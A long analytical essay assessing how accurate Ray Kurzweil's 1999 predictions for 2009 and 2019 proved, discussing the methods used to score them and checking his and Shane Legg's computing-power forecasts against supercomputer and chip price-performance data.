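The book says that in 2009 "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", but that local roads "are still predominantly conventional". These are two separate predictions on Armstrong's list. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, so a forecast that failed scored 50 per cent.

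In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, some readers defended the split because each half makes its own claim and either could be true without the other. Others replied that the second half adds almost nothing, since saying that intelligent roads are mainly for long journeys already implies that local roads are ordinary. For scoring, the objection seems stronger, because a forecaster who followed every bold claim with a remark that most things will stay as they are would rarely score below half.

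Kurzweil's list of 147 predictions includes hits of this kind. He split a sentence about computer games into two claims, that they surround the player with sights and sounds and that a satisfactory sense of touch "is not yet available", and marked both correct. He split another sentence into a claim that virtually all communication is encrypted, which he rated partially correct, and a claim that governments can obtain the keys, which he rated correct.

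The engineer's rule has the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster gets 78 per cent of single claims right and the claims are independent. If an assessor groups the claims in pairs and requires both to be true, the score drops to 0.78 × 0.78, or 61 per cent. With groups of three, it drops to 47 per cent. In practice, claims in the same sentence usually tend to be right or wrong together, so the drop would be smaller, but a strict rule about the word "and" can still lower a good forecaster's score by many points.

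Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also lower the score. If three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth fails, a list that separates them has four misses, while a more forgiving list might have one. More broadly, many of the predictions are not independent. At least nine of Kurzweil's 147 concern the sale and distribution of books, music and films as digital files, including buying a file, renting it, downloading it and sharing it with a family. He marked eight of them correct and one essentially correct, but together they amount to one important correct prediction, or perhaps two.

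Overlap like this makes a long list of predictions look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose the 147 predictions fell into 21 groups of seven, and any two outcomes in a group had a correlation of one half. Statisticians would divide 147 by 1 + 6 × ½, which gives about 37. The list would then be as much evidence of Kurzweil's accuracy as 37 unrelated predictions. This correlation is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

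The predictions about digital files also show how easily a grader can be inconsistent. Under computers, Kurzweil predicted that books, albums and films would typically have no physical object associated with them, and he marked this correct for 2009. Under business, he predicted that most purchases of such things would involve no physical object, but he admitted that this was "not quite realized in 2009" and marked it "essentially correct".

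### Who should judge?

Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a high score and some control over the results. Four of his hits concern pocket-sized machines that read to blind people and help them find their way, and for all four he cited a reader that his own company had introduced in 2008. These are real successes, but they show that he could carry out his own plans rather than predict what other people would build and buy.

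One commenter on Armstrong's results argued that ordinary outside judges lean towards "false" because they do not know what technology already exists. Another proposed testing this by showing the judges Kurzweil's arguments and seeing how many changed their minds. Nobody seems to have tried this test, which would separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about what the predictions mean.

The two groups of volunteers rated the same statements on the same scale, but their totals for "true" and "weakly true" differed by 12 points, which gives some idea of how much the choice of judge matters. The nine direct volunteers supplied roughly 500 ratings, an average of about three per statement. One rated all 172 statements, while most of the others rated fewer than half.

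The 42 per cent is the share of ratings that were favourable, which could be quite different from the share of predictions that came true. Suppose ten judges rate ten predictions, and for each prediction one judge says "true" and nine say "false". Ten per cent of the ratings are favourable, although no prediction won a majority. Armstrong gave each of the nine volunteers equal weight to check whether the busiest had distorted the result, and it made very little difference. That check doesn't show how many predictions won general agreement.

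The engineer preferred to average each prediction's ratings and round to the nearest point on the scale, but this overcorrects. If eight judges rate a prediction 1 ("true") and two rate it 5 ("false"), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true" despite the large majority for "true". A count of the predictions that most judges accepted would be easier to interpret than either figure.

### Better than chance?

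Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. Readers immediately asked what the chance rate was. The chance of guessing a die roll is 1 in 6 because we know all the possible outcomes, but nobody can list everything Kurzweil might have said about 2009. The chance rate would be close to zero if we drew predictions at random from every sentence about the future, since nearly all would be absurd, but it could be quite high if we drew them from what a well-informed engineer might have said in 1999. A reply in the discussion conceded that there was no decent way to establish a base rate and that the comparison with chance rested on a subjective impression.

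A contrarian who read the book in 1999 and rejected every statement in it would have beaten Kurzweil by 46 to 42 on the first group's ratings and by 57 to 30 on the second group's. But the contrarian would have had an easier job. Several readers pointed out that much of the difficulty of prediction is in thinking of a specific possibility, and Kurzweil had already done that. If one in three of his more surprising ideas came true, an investor might have found the book very useful and the contrarian's advice worthless.

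The score then depends on which ideas were surprising, and that is hard to judge afterwards. Admirers often praise Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of a society connected by computer networks. The forecast was correct, but someone could have made it by looking at France. Rennie replied in IEEE Spectrum that by 1987 the French had almost three million terminals for Minitel, a state-backed service on which people looked up telephone numbers, bought train tickets and chatted with strangers.

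A fairer baseline would come from people who wrote down their expectations at the time, and even a few dozen such records would be more informative than any argument about chance. One of Armstrong's readers remembered marking, as a high-school student, which of the book's predictions they agreed with, and offered to look for the copy.

### How have other forecasters done?

The engineer compared Kurzweil with other people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. He scored the part he read of a 1997 book by the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent, and a 1998 book by the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent. Most of the others had been too vague to score or had written about dates still far off. By this standard, Kurzweil's record was poor but typical of futurists.

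He then added some forecasters he already believed to be good, which he acknowledged made the comparison less independent. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, most of them about software over the following five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan mostly waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it, so his perfect record shows excellent judgment about which bets to accept but gives little idea of what the future will look like. A raw success rate will always favour a forecaster like Caplan over one like Kurzweil, regardless of how informative their predictions are.

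Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a kinder view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022). He relied partly on Arb Research, a small consultancy that had collected and scored old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb sorted them into "unambiguously right", "unambiguously wrong" and a third category for ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky compared only the first two. Using the volunteers' ratings, he placed Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable hits. He argued that if casual forecasters had done tolerably well, people who now study the distant future more carefully deserve some trust.

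The engineer objected that Karnofsky had rounded up by excluding near misses. He argued that these should count as wrong and that only ambiguous cases should be excluded. If 20 predictions are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are in the middle, half of them near misses, Karnofsky's method gives 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent, and the engineer's gives 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. He also found that Arb had counted as right some statements that could hardly have been wrong. Some were only claims that a thing "may well" happen or that an existing problem would become more apparent, and one was a string of questions.

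Even so, he accepted that the three novelists would score well above Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon after these corrections. Arb itself noted that the novelists' predictions were usually vague and almost never named a year and a measurable result. This makes them easier to satisfy, so the higher scores may not mean that the novelists understood the future better. Kurzweil's willingness to name years puts him at a disadvantage in this comparison, but it also makes his record worth checking.

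### The missing probabilities

Kurzweil wrote about 2009 as if describing the present, without indicating that he was more confident about lighter laptops than about intelligent roads. Forecasters who state probabilities can score better by giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

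Suppose that 42 per cent of the 172 statements came true. If Kurzweil had given each a probability of 95 per cent, his Brier score would be about 0.52, far worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50 per cent. If he had given each 40 per cent, his score would be about 0.24, slightly better than 0.25. He could have done better still by giving high probabilities to the safe statements and low ones to the bold statements. The book's confident tone suggests probabilities nearer 95 than 40 per cent, but readers have to guess how much confidence he meant them to place in any single prediction.

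## Were the predictions for 2019 wrong or only early?

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also made predictions for 2019, and in the spring of 2020 Armstrong repeated his exercise with many more judges. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), he divided these predictions into 105 statements and sent them to volunteers in random order. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned a total of 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement. Each statement received about 29 ratings, roughly ten times as many as his direct volunteers gave each one in 2013.

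The results were worse than for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown as 12 per cent "true", 12 per cent "weakly true", 10 per cent "cannot decide", 15 per cent "weakly false" and 52 per cent "false". (Rounding takes the total to 101.)

| | For 2009, nine volunteers | For 2009, second group | For 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
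| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |

The favourable share was 18 points lower than the nine volunteers' figure but only six points lower than the second group's, so the choice of judges could account for much of the fall. Both comparisons show a fall, so Kurzweil probably did worse over twenty years than over ten, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

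In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019 and to disregard how obvious a prediction was. He said that "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true, and that a forecast of a major pandemic in 2018 would count as false or weakly false because of its date. Under these rules, a predicted technology that arrived in 2021 counts as a miss, so the scores cannot distinguish predictions that were wrong from those that were only early.

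### What the judges agreed on

Armstrong measured disagreement among the judges by the standard deviation of their ratings. It is 0 when all the judges give the same rating and 2 when half say "true" and the other half "false". The average over the 105 statements was 0.97, which he called a medium tendency to agree.

The judges were unanimous on five statements, and they called all five false:

- Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images, projected through displays worn at the eye.
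- A person can be fooled about whether someone is physically present or only projected.
- An "all-enveloping tactile environment" is widely available and fully convincing.
- People commonly use it for medical examinations and for sex, with human or simulated partners.
- People often prefer it even when a human partner is nearby.

All five predictions concern virtual reality, and the last two depended on the third, a convincing sense of touch. By the book's standard, the imitation had to match the resolution of human touch and reproduce pressure, temperature, texture and moisture. Headsets were on sale by 2019, but nothing on the market came near that. Kurzweil had also expected virtual experiences to earn more than any other kind of art or entertainment. Armstrong commented that technologists always think virtual reality is imminent, much as Hollywood always thinks mass-market 3D is.

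The two best-rated statements were about society. The judges gave an average rating of 1.3, where 1 means "true", to the statement that the human underclass "continues as an issue". They gave 1.4 to the statement that people use near-unbreakable encryption but privacy remains a major political issue, with databases recording almost everything a person does. Armstrong defended both. He thought the first was less obvious in 1999, when many people expected utopian changes, and that the second was a real achievement. The privacy forecast seems impressive because it included both the technology and the reason it would not solve the problem. The underclass forecast was mostly that something would stay the same.

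The judges disagreed most over the statement that computation is everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". Their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7, about what would result if three-quarters of them chose one end of the scale and a quarter chose the other. Armstrong suspected that they differed over the words "everywhere" and "rarely", or over whose problem it was. The timing may also have mattered, because they rated the statement in April 2020, when schools had closed and pupils without computers were suddenly in the news.

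The statement that electronic devices had fully replaced spinning disks came next, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Armstrong considered it simply false. Data centres still used huge numbers of spinning disks, but many new laptops had none, so a judge who overlooked the word "fully" could reasonably have been more generous.

More than 46 per cent of the judges could not decide whether it was "now fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. This was probably because scientists had recognised most of it long before 1999. One reader pointed out that the Greek anatomist Herophilus had already distinguished the cerebrum from the cerebellum. The statement reads more like an introduction to the next prediction, about understanding the brain's algorithms, than a separate forecast.

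### Did the software forecasts do better?

In about 2020, a reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* reviewed the 2019 predictions and suggested that Kurzweil tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but does much better on software. The reader cited speech recognition, automatic transcription, translation apps that work in ordinary conversation, and glasses that caption speech as people talk, all of which had become usable only in the previous few years. The reader also doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them by extending the methods of the time, which relied on statistics about short sequences of words or sounds.

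The failures in hardware and biology were large. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, to be a prevalent form of computing circuitry by 2019, but chips were still made of silicon. His forecast for the price-performance of computing is separate, since it doesn't depend on what chips are made of. He also expected the human lifespan to exceed one hundred years, but life expectancy in the United States in 2019 was about 79 and had recently been falling.

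Armstrong's scores only partly support the reader's suggestion. The five unanimous failures fit it, since they all needed new displays or an artificial sense of touch. But the statement about spinning disks was also a hardware forecast, and it divided the judges. The privacy statement involved encryption, which is software, but it probably scored well at least partly because of its political half. A proper test would sort all 105 statements by type before anyone looked at the ratings, then compare the averages. Armstrong published the average and the spread for every statement, so someone could still do this.

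One reader looked for patterns in the ratings using principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few factors underlying many measurements. The largest factor explained only 14 per cent of the variation, and the next three explained 11, 9 and 8 per cent, so a single divide between software and hardware doesn't seem to have dominated the ratings. However, the reader was not sure they had used the method correctly, and the analysis may have picked up differences between judges more than differences between predictions.

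Kurzweil seems to have done worst where a prediction required companies to invent, manufacture and sell a new physical object, even if much of what it did was software. Translation and transcription could run on phones that people already owned, so millions of people could use them within months of the software becoming good enough. Captions in glasses needed the same software and also a new device that people were willing to wear.

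### Two ways of being late

Armstrong mentioned a suggestion that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If so, Kurzweil might have been right about the events but dated them too early. Everything might happen about ten years later than he said, or progress since 1999 might have run at half the speed he expected, so that something he predicted for twenty years ahead would take forty.

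| Kurzweil's date | With a fixed ten-year delay | At half speed since 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

Under both hypotheses, the predictions for 2009 come true in 2019, so we can't use the observation that prompted the hypotheses to choose between them. Scoring the 2019 predictions again in 2029 could help us choose. If the delay is fixed, most of them should be true by then. If progress is half as fast as Kurzweil expected, the world of 2029 would resemble the one he expected in 2014, and many of the predictions should still be false. Under both hypotheses, most should be true by 2039, so a low score then would be evidence against both.

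The claim that the 2009 predictions came true by 2019 is itself shaky. When a reader asked whether anyone had shown this, Armstrong could offer only a link to a forum discussion. The individual cases are mixed. *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations* (2017) describes translating telephones and telemedicine, both predicted for 2009, as only then emerging, which is roughly consistent with either hypothesis. Kurzweil had also expected people to create most text by speaking in 2009, but dictating a blog post was still awkward in 2017. A commenter on Slashdot noted in 2020 that people still did not make most routine purchases by talking to a "virtual personality", another prediction for 2009.

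Some predicted advances have moved further away. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this around 2029, about 13 years away. This fits neither hypothesis, since both assume that every predicted advance gets closer as time passes.

One of Armstrong's readers put the probability of the fixed delay at about 15 per cent and of half speed at about 25 per cent, leaving 60 per cent for neither. Armstrong doubted there would be a consistent pattern and expected some predictions to be right, some premature and some wrong. The evidence so far supports his view. Captioning software arrived close to the predicted date, but convincing artificial touch is still far off, so no single delay fits both.

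### Why a later score will look better

A higher score in 2029 would not by itself show that Kurzweil was right but early. Armstrong pointed out that many of the statements are "once true, always true". A widely used technology usually stays in use or is replaced by something better, so the score for a list of such statements can rise over time but rarely falls.

Suppose that 24 per cent of the statements were true in 2019, and that each of the others has an invented 3 per cent chance of coming true in any later year, for reasons unconnected with Kurzweil's dates. The score would rise to about 44 per cent in 2029 and 59 per cent in 2039. Kurzweil would seem vindicated, even though his dates in this example contained no information about when anything would happen. A fairer test would record the year each statement came true. If the predictions were all about ten years early, successes would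 cluster around 2029, but a constant 3 per cent chance would produce no such cluster. It would also help to score other people's forecasts from the 1990s at the same late date, since their scores would rise with time too.

The pandemic produced an exception. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2019 most interactions between teachers and students, and most meetings, would be remote. Both predictions were false in 2019, became true in many countries within a few weeks in spring 2020, and became false again as schools and offices reopened. Armstrong had told the judges to ignore the effects of COVID-19 because nobody knew which changes would last. In a comment on his instructions, one reader argued that these predictions would not have counted as successes anyway, because Kurzweil was describing normal life, not an emergency.

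Throughout the 2010s, the technology was good enough for people to hold most of their meetings online, but they chose not to. Kurzweil may therefore have been right about what computers would be able to do by 2019 but wrong about what people would want, and a delay in technical progress doesn't explain that error.

### Where five of the AI predictions stand now

Five of the book's predictions about AI were false or at best doubtful in 2019 and have since fared differently from one another. These five were hand-picked, so they are not a reliable guide to how all 105 statements would score today.

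Kurzweil predicted that most of the world's computation would go to neural nets and genetic algorithms, which improve a design by repeatedly varying it and keeping the best versions. The neural net part is now plausible. In the year to January 2025, the chip company Nvidia sold about $115 billion of data-centre equipment, largely for running neural nets, roughly twice Intel's entire revenue for 2024. Sales are only a rough guide to how much computation is done, but Nvidia's chips also perform far more operations per second than ordinary processors. Genetic algorithms have remained a minor technique, so a strict judge could still mark the prediction false.

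He also expected deaf people to read other people's speech on displays in their glasses. In September 2025 Meta began selling glasses that can show live captions and translations in front of the wearer's eye, but few people own them, and he had predicted routine use.

The simulated partners in the unanimously rejected statement about touch now partly exist. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, reported in 2025 that 72 per cent of the teenagers it surveyed had tried an AI companion, a program designed to converse like a friend or a character. These companions communicate by text and voice, but Kurzweil's statement required physical sensation, so it is still false. The AI it required has advanced much further than the hardware.

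One prediction for 2019 was that virtual artists "with their own reputations" would be emerging in all the arts. In 2020 one of Armstrong's readers thought that the methods for generating music had existed for years, but that companies with large music collections cared more about their relations with producers than about using those methods. In July 2025 the Velvet Sundown, a band whose songs and pictures were AI-generated, had about a million monthly listeners on Spotify. Much of its fame came from the argument over whether it was real, but the prediction was only that such artists would be emerging, and for music at least that now looks true.

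The prediction about driving has fared worst. Kurzweil wrote that automated systems would be highly reliable and installed in "nearly all roads". By 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, which is far short of nearly all roads. Waymo puts its sensors and computers in the car and needs no special equipment in the road. Driverless cars could therefore become common everywhere without this prediction coming true as he wrote it.

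## Did computing power follow the predicted curves?

Legg and Kurzweil both made numerical forecasts of computing power, which are easier to check than most predictions. Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. Legg's 2020 figure was a little too high and Kurzweil's was far too high, though the size of Kurzweil's error depends on what counts as a calculation.

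### Legg's supercomputers

Legg based his graph on scores from LINPACK, a benchmark in which a computer solves a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers (about 16 significant digits). The TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers uses the same benchmark, so his figures are directly comparable with those on the list.

Japan's Fugaku ranked first in November 2020, at 442 petaflops (TOP500, 2020). Frontier, in Tennessee, was the first machine on the list to pass an exaflop (TOP500, *June 2022*, 2022). China's LineShine took first place in June 2026 and still held it in November (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026).

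| Date | Fastest machine on the list | Petaflops (10^15 FLOPS) | Legg's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Jaguar | 1.76 | |
| November 2020 | Fugaku | 442 | about 1,000 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1,102 | |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2,198 | |
| Before 2030 | | | about 100,000 |

Legg's forecast for 2020 was too high by a factor of 2.3, and the list reached his figure about eighteen months late. That is a good result, given that the record rose 250-fold over the eleven years. The record doubled about every 17 months, while his forecast required a doubling every 14 months. A forecast that assumed a doubling every two years, in line with Moore's law, would have been about 80 petaflops, too low by a factor of more than five.

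He may have been closer than the list suggests. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that, by many accounts, China already had two exascale machines, one of them running for more than a year, but neither had been submitted to the list. If so, the first exaflop machine was running by early 2021.

The second forecast now looks out of reach. Between November 2020 and November 2026 the record rose only fivefold, doubling about every 31 months. To reach 10^20 FLOPS by the last list before 2030, it would have to rise another 45-fold in three years, doubling every six and a half months. At the pace of the past six years, it would reach that speed around 2041. Oak Ridge, which runs Frontier, expects its next leading machine, Discovery, in 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Discovery would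 have to be about 74 times as fast as Frontier to meet the forecast.

Electricity is another obstacle. Jaguar drew about 7 megawatts and LineShine draws 42, so a sixfold rise in power accounts for part of the 1,250-fold gain in speed between them. The rest came from efficiency, which doubled roughly every 26 months. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) names Germany's JUPITER as the most efficient exascale machine on the list. Even at JUPITER's efficiency, a machine running at 10^20 FLOPS would draw about 1.6 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce.

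However, the list no longer includes many of the largest computers. Only 27 new systems joined it in November 2026, the fewest ever. In ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the list's organisers attribute this to AI companies buying up memory and other components. This cannot be the whole explanation, because insideHPC's *At SC20* (2020) reported the organisers' remark about a flattening growth curve, two years before the AI boom began.

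Those AI companies rarely need 16 digits. Neural networks work well with 8-bit numbers, which chips can multiply much faster. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 2 × 10^15 such calculations per second, so about 50,000 of them together can perform 10^20. ITPro cites an estimate that the two largest AI data centres together have the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s. Legg's prediction of 10^20 was therefore too optimistic for LINPACK, the measure he chose, but AI data centres have exceeded it in 8-bit arithmetic.

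One benchmark falls between the two. It lets a supercomputer do most of the calculation with shorter numbers and then correct the answer to full accuracy. Fugaku reached 2 exaflops on it in November 2020, which would have met Legg's first forecast on time. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine, which has no special hardware for short numbers, reaches 7.92 exaflops on the same benchmark.

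### Kurzweil's $1,000

Kurzweil repeated the 2023 date in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, and added that the same 10^16 calculations per second would cost one cent around 2037. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a review of his ideas, concluded that computing had fallen two orders of magnitude short of the 2023 figure, even on his own data.

Those data are in the appendix to Kurzweil's 2024 book, which lists record-setting machines from the German engineer Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939 to Google's TPU v5e of 2023, a chip designed for neural networks. The v5e provides about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. According to a posted summary, Kurzweil gave the same figure for a Google computer in a TED talk. At that rate, $1,000 buys about 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second, one seventy-seventh of the forecast, so the review is right.

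From the same data, Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every sixteen months, the rate he also gives in the text. His old formula required a 220,000-fold rise over the same years, or a doubling about every twelve months. Slower growth explains a factor of 20 in the shortfall. The remaining factor of about four already existed in 2005, when the best machine was below the curve, at least when priced in 2023 dollars.

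A doubling time of sixteen months since 2005 is still fast. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* cites a total increase of 20 quadrillion times over about eighty years, which matches the first and last machines on Kurzweil's list. Subtracting the growth since 2005 gives an average doubling time of about 19.5 months for 1939 to 2005, so a defender could say that growth is still speeding up slightly. But in 2004 Kurzweil had already put the doubling time at about one year. In 2024 he described the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, which means ordinary exponential growth rather than the double exponential growth of his earlier work.

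He nevertheless wrote in the same book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". The 2045 date depends on $1,000 buying 10^26 calculations per second by then. Reaching that level from the 2023 figure would take 39 or 40 doublings in 22 years, or one every 6.7 months. If computing power per dollar doubled every sixteen months, it would reach that level around 2076.

*Halfway to the Singularity*, by contrast, is too pessimistic. It predicts that $1,000 will buy at most about 10^19 calculations per second in 2045, and more probably 10^15 to 10^16. The upper figure implies that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. The lower range implies a doubling every three and a half to seven and a half years, which is slower than the recent trends in AI chips.

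### The same chip, measured several ways

Kurzweil's shortfall could be much larger or somewhat smaller than 77-fold, depending on the kind of numbers the chip is processing. The H100 is a useful example because it handles several kinds. *Chip performance per dollar*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts its price at $30,000 in 2023. The speeds below come from Nvidia's specifications, and the last column assumes a doubling every 2.1 years from 2023.

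| Kind of arithmetic | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Times short of 10^16 | Would reach 10^16 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 4,500 | 2048 |
| 16-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 | 300 | 2040 |
| 8-bit | 6.6 × 10^13 | 150 | 2038 |
| 8-bit, skipping zeros | 1.3 × 10^14 | 76 | 2036 |

The last row assumes that half of the numbers in the network are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them. Many networks don't meet that condition, so the row's figure is closer to an advertising figure than to normal performance. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a LessWrong post that defends Kurzweil's upward-bending curve, uses this figure for the H100 and gets 1.29 × 10^14 per $1,000, which is still 77 times too low to match the prediction.

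Computing fell short of Kurzweil's forecast even in the 8-bit rows, which seem the fairest test because his curve already counted less demanding neural-network calculations from 2000 onwards.

Newer machines widen the speed gap between kinds of arithmetic. Lux, a supercomputer that opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026, can in theory perform 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers and 40 exaflops with 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Its measured LINPACK speed is 221 petaflops. Switching a trend line from 64-bit to 4-bit arithmetic can therefore raise it more than 100-fold with no change in the machine. This may explain why Kurzweil's talk credited a new Nvidia chip with half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, nearly four times the Google figure. Nvidia had just advertised a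 chip with 20 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, which at a price of $40,000 is exactly half a trillion calculations per second per dollar.

Specialisation also matters when the arithmetic stays the same. The LessWrong post lists AMD's RX 7600, a $270 gaming card, at 21.5 trillion calculations per second, its speed with 32-bit numbers. That is about 36 times as much 32-bit performance per dollar as the H100 offers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares chips at 32 bits but includes only those that developers have used to train large AI models or that manufacturers designed for machine learning. Its graph would omit an ordinary gaming card, as well as most of the H100's advantage, which comes from calculating with shorter numbers.

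Using rental prices requires another choice, which is how long to rent for. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, five of them provide about 10^16 8-bit calculations per second for $10 an hour, so $1,000 buys Kurzweil's 10^16 for 100 hours. Renting was a poor bargain until recently, and AI Impacts estimated that cloud computing in 2015 cost around a hundred times as much as other ways of getting computing power.

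Kurzweil's last data point depends on this choice, since Google rents out its TPUs rather than selling them. His figure implies a price of about $3,000 for a v5e. The LessWrong post derives a price of $4,730 from hourly rental rates, which would make the shortfall 120-fold instead of 77-fold. Epoch AI instead uses what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners for chips. Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit, which is most of the price, so part of the difference in value between these chips and Nvidia's comes from accounting.

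Adjusting for inflation makes less difference. Kurzweil's 2024 data are in 2023 dollars. If his original $1,000 meant year-2000 dollars, it was worth about $1,770 in 2023, which reduces the shortfall from 77-fold to 43-fold.

Changing what is measured can also hide a slowdown. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips and every 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. At those rates, price-performance would rise 150-fold to 380-fold over 18 years, compared with 11,200-fold on Kurzweil's list. Most of the difference probably comes from what he counted as the best machine, since his list switches from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and then to Google's AI chips.

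The investor Steve Jurvetson keeps Kurzweil's older chart up to date. In *The Moore's Law update for 128 years* (2024), he colours the points to show the trend passing from one kind of chip to the next, and mentions the thousands of slower machines he leaves out. Kurzweil holds that the trend continues through such changes, which is a reasonable view for anyone who wants to run neural networks. But Jurvetson also wrote, in *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), that the computing $1,000 buys had doubled every year for 35 years. Annual doubling would have given a 260,000-fold rise between 2005 and 2023, 23 times the rise Kurzweil found.

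### Why the pace fell

For about thirty years, engineers could make transistors smaller, faster and more numerous without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A transistor's switching power is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches.

Dennard scaling made each generation of chips about 40 per cent faster in addition to doubling the number of transistors. When engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage in the same proportion, capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as often. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip, and the heat from each square millimetre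 stays the same.

It broke down around 2005 because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor is a switch, and one that turns on at a very low voltage never turns fully off. The current that leaks through it rises exponentially as that threshold falls. If the voltage stays fixed in the example above, the power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, which is almost unchanged. With twice as many transistors in the same area, the heat doubles in every generation. Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds at around 3 or 4 billion cycles per second.

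Legg understood this when he made his forecast. Replying to a comment on his post, he explained that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency, so 100 cores running at a tenth of the speed use the same energy as one core at full speed and do ten times the work, if the task can be split into parts that run at the same time. He noted that graphics chips were already heading that way. LineShine uses the same approach, with 13.8 million cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second, a lower clock speed than that of a good desktop computer in 2002.

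But not every task can be divided so neatly among cores. If 5 per cent of a program has to run one step after another, no number of cores can make it more than 20 times faster. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers, which is easy to split across many cores, so AI could keep benefiting from new chips after many other programs had stopped. Kurzweil's curve did not distinguish between these cases, and its predictions were wrong even for the computing best suited to the new chips.

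Memory has also fallen behind processors, which cannot run at full speed while they wait for data. Epoch AI found that chip speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and the rate at which chips can read memory doubled only about every four. LineShine scores 2,198 petaflops on LINPACK but only 22 on a benchmark that requires moving much more data, and it leads the world on both. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* reports that the price of memory fell tenfold every five years on average from 1957 to 2020, but much more slowly after 2010.

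Transistors also began to shrink more slowly. Intel had brought out a new generation about every two years, but after introducing one in 2014, it took roughly five years to reach volume production of the next. AI Impacts estimates that computing's performance per watt doubled every year and a half until 2000 but only every two and a half years by 2015.

Price-performance improved most slowly in the mid-2010s. AI Impacts estimated from data up to early 2017 that the price of a given amount of computing was taking 10 to 16 years to fall tenfold, whereas Kurzweil's formula required a tenfold fall about every three and a half years. Much of the recovery since then has come from chips designed for neural networks. Although this shift resembles one of Kurzweil's handovers, the new chips still use silicon transistors, and much of their advantage comes from using fewer bits per number. Designers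 have already gone from 32 bits to 4 and can halve that only twice more before reaching a single bit.

### How far could anyone extend the trend?

Kurzweil's claim about the past had good statistical support. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*, tested six long data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. They rejected plain exponential growth in all six but could not reject growth with a shrinking doubling time, though they questioned whether such growth could last.

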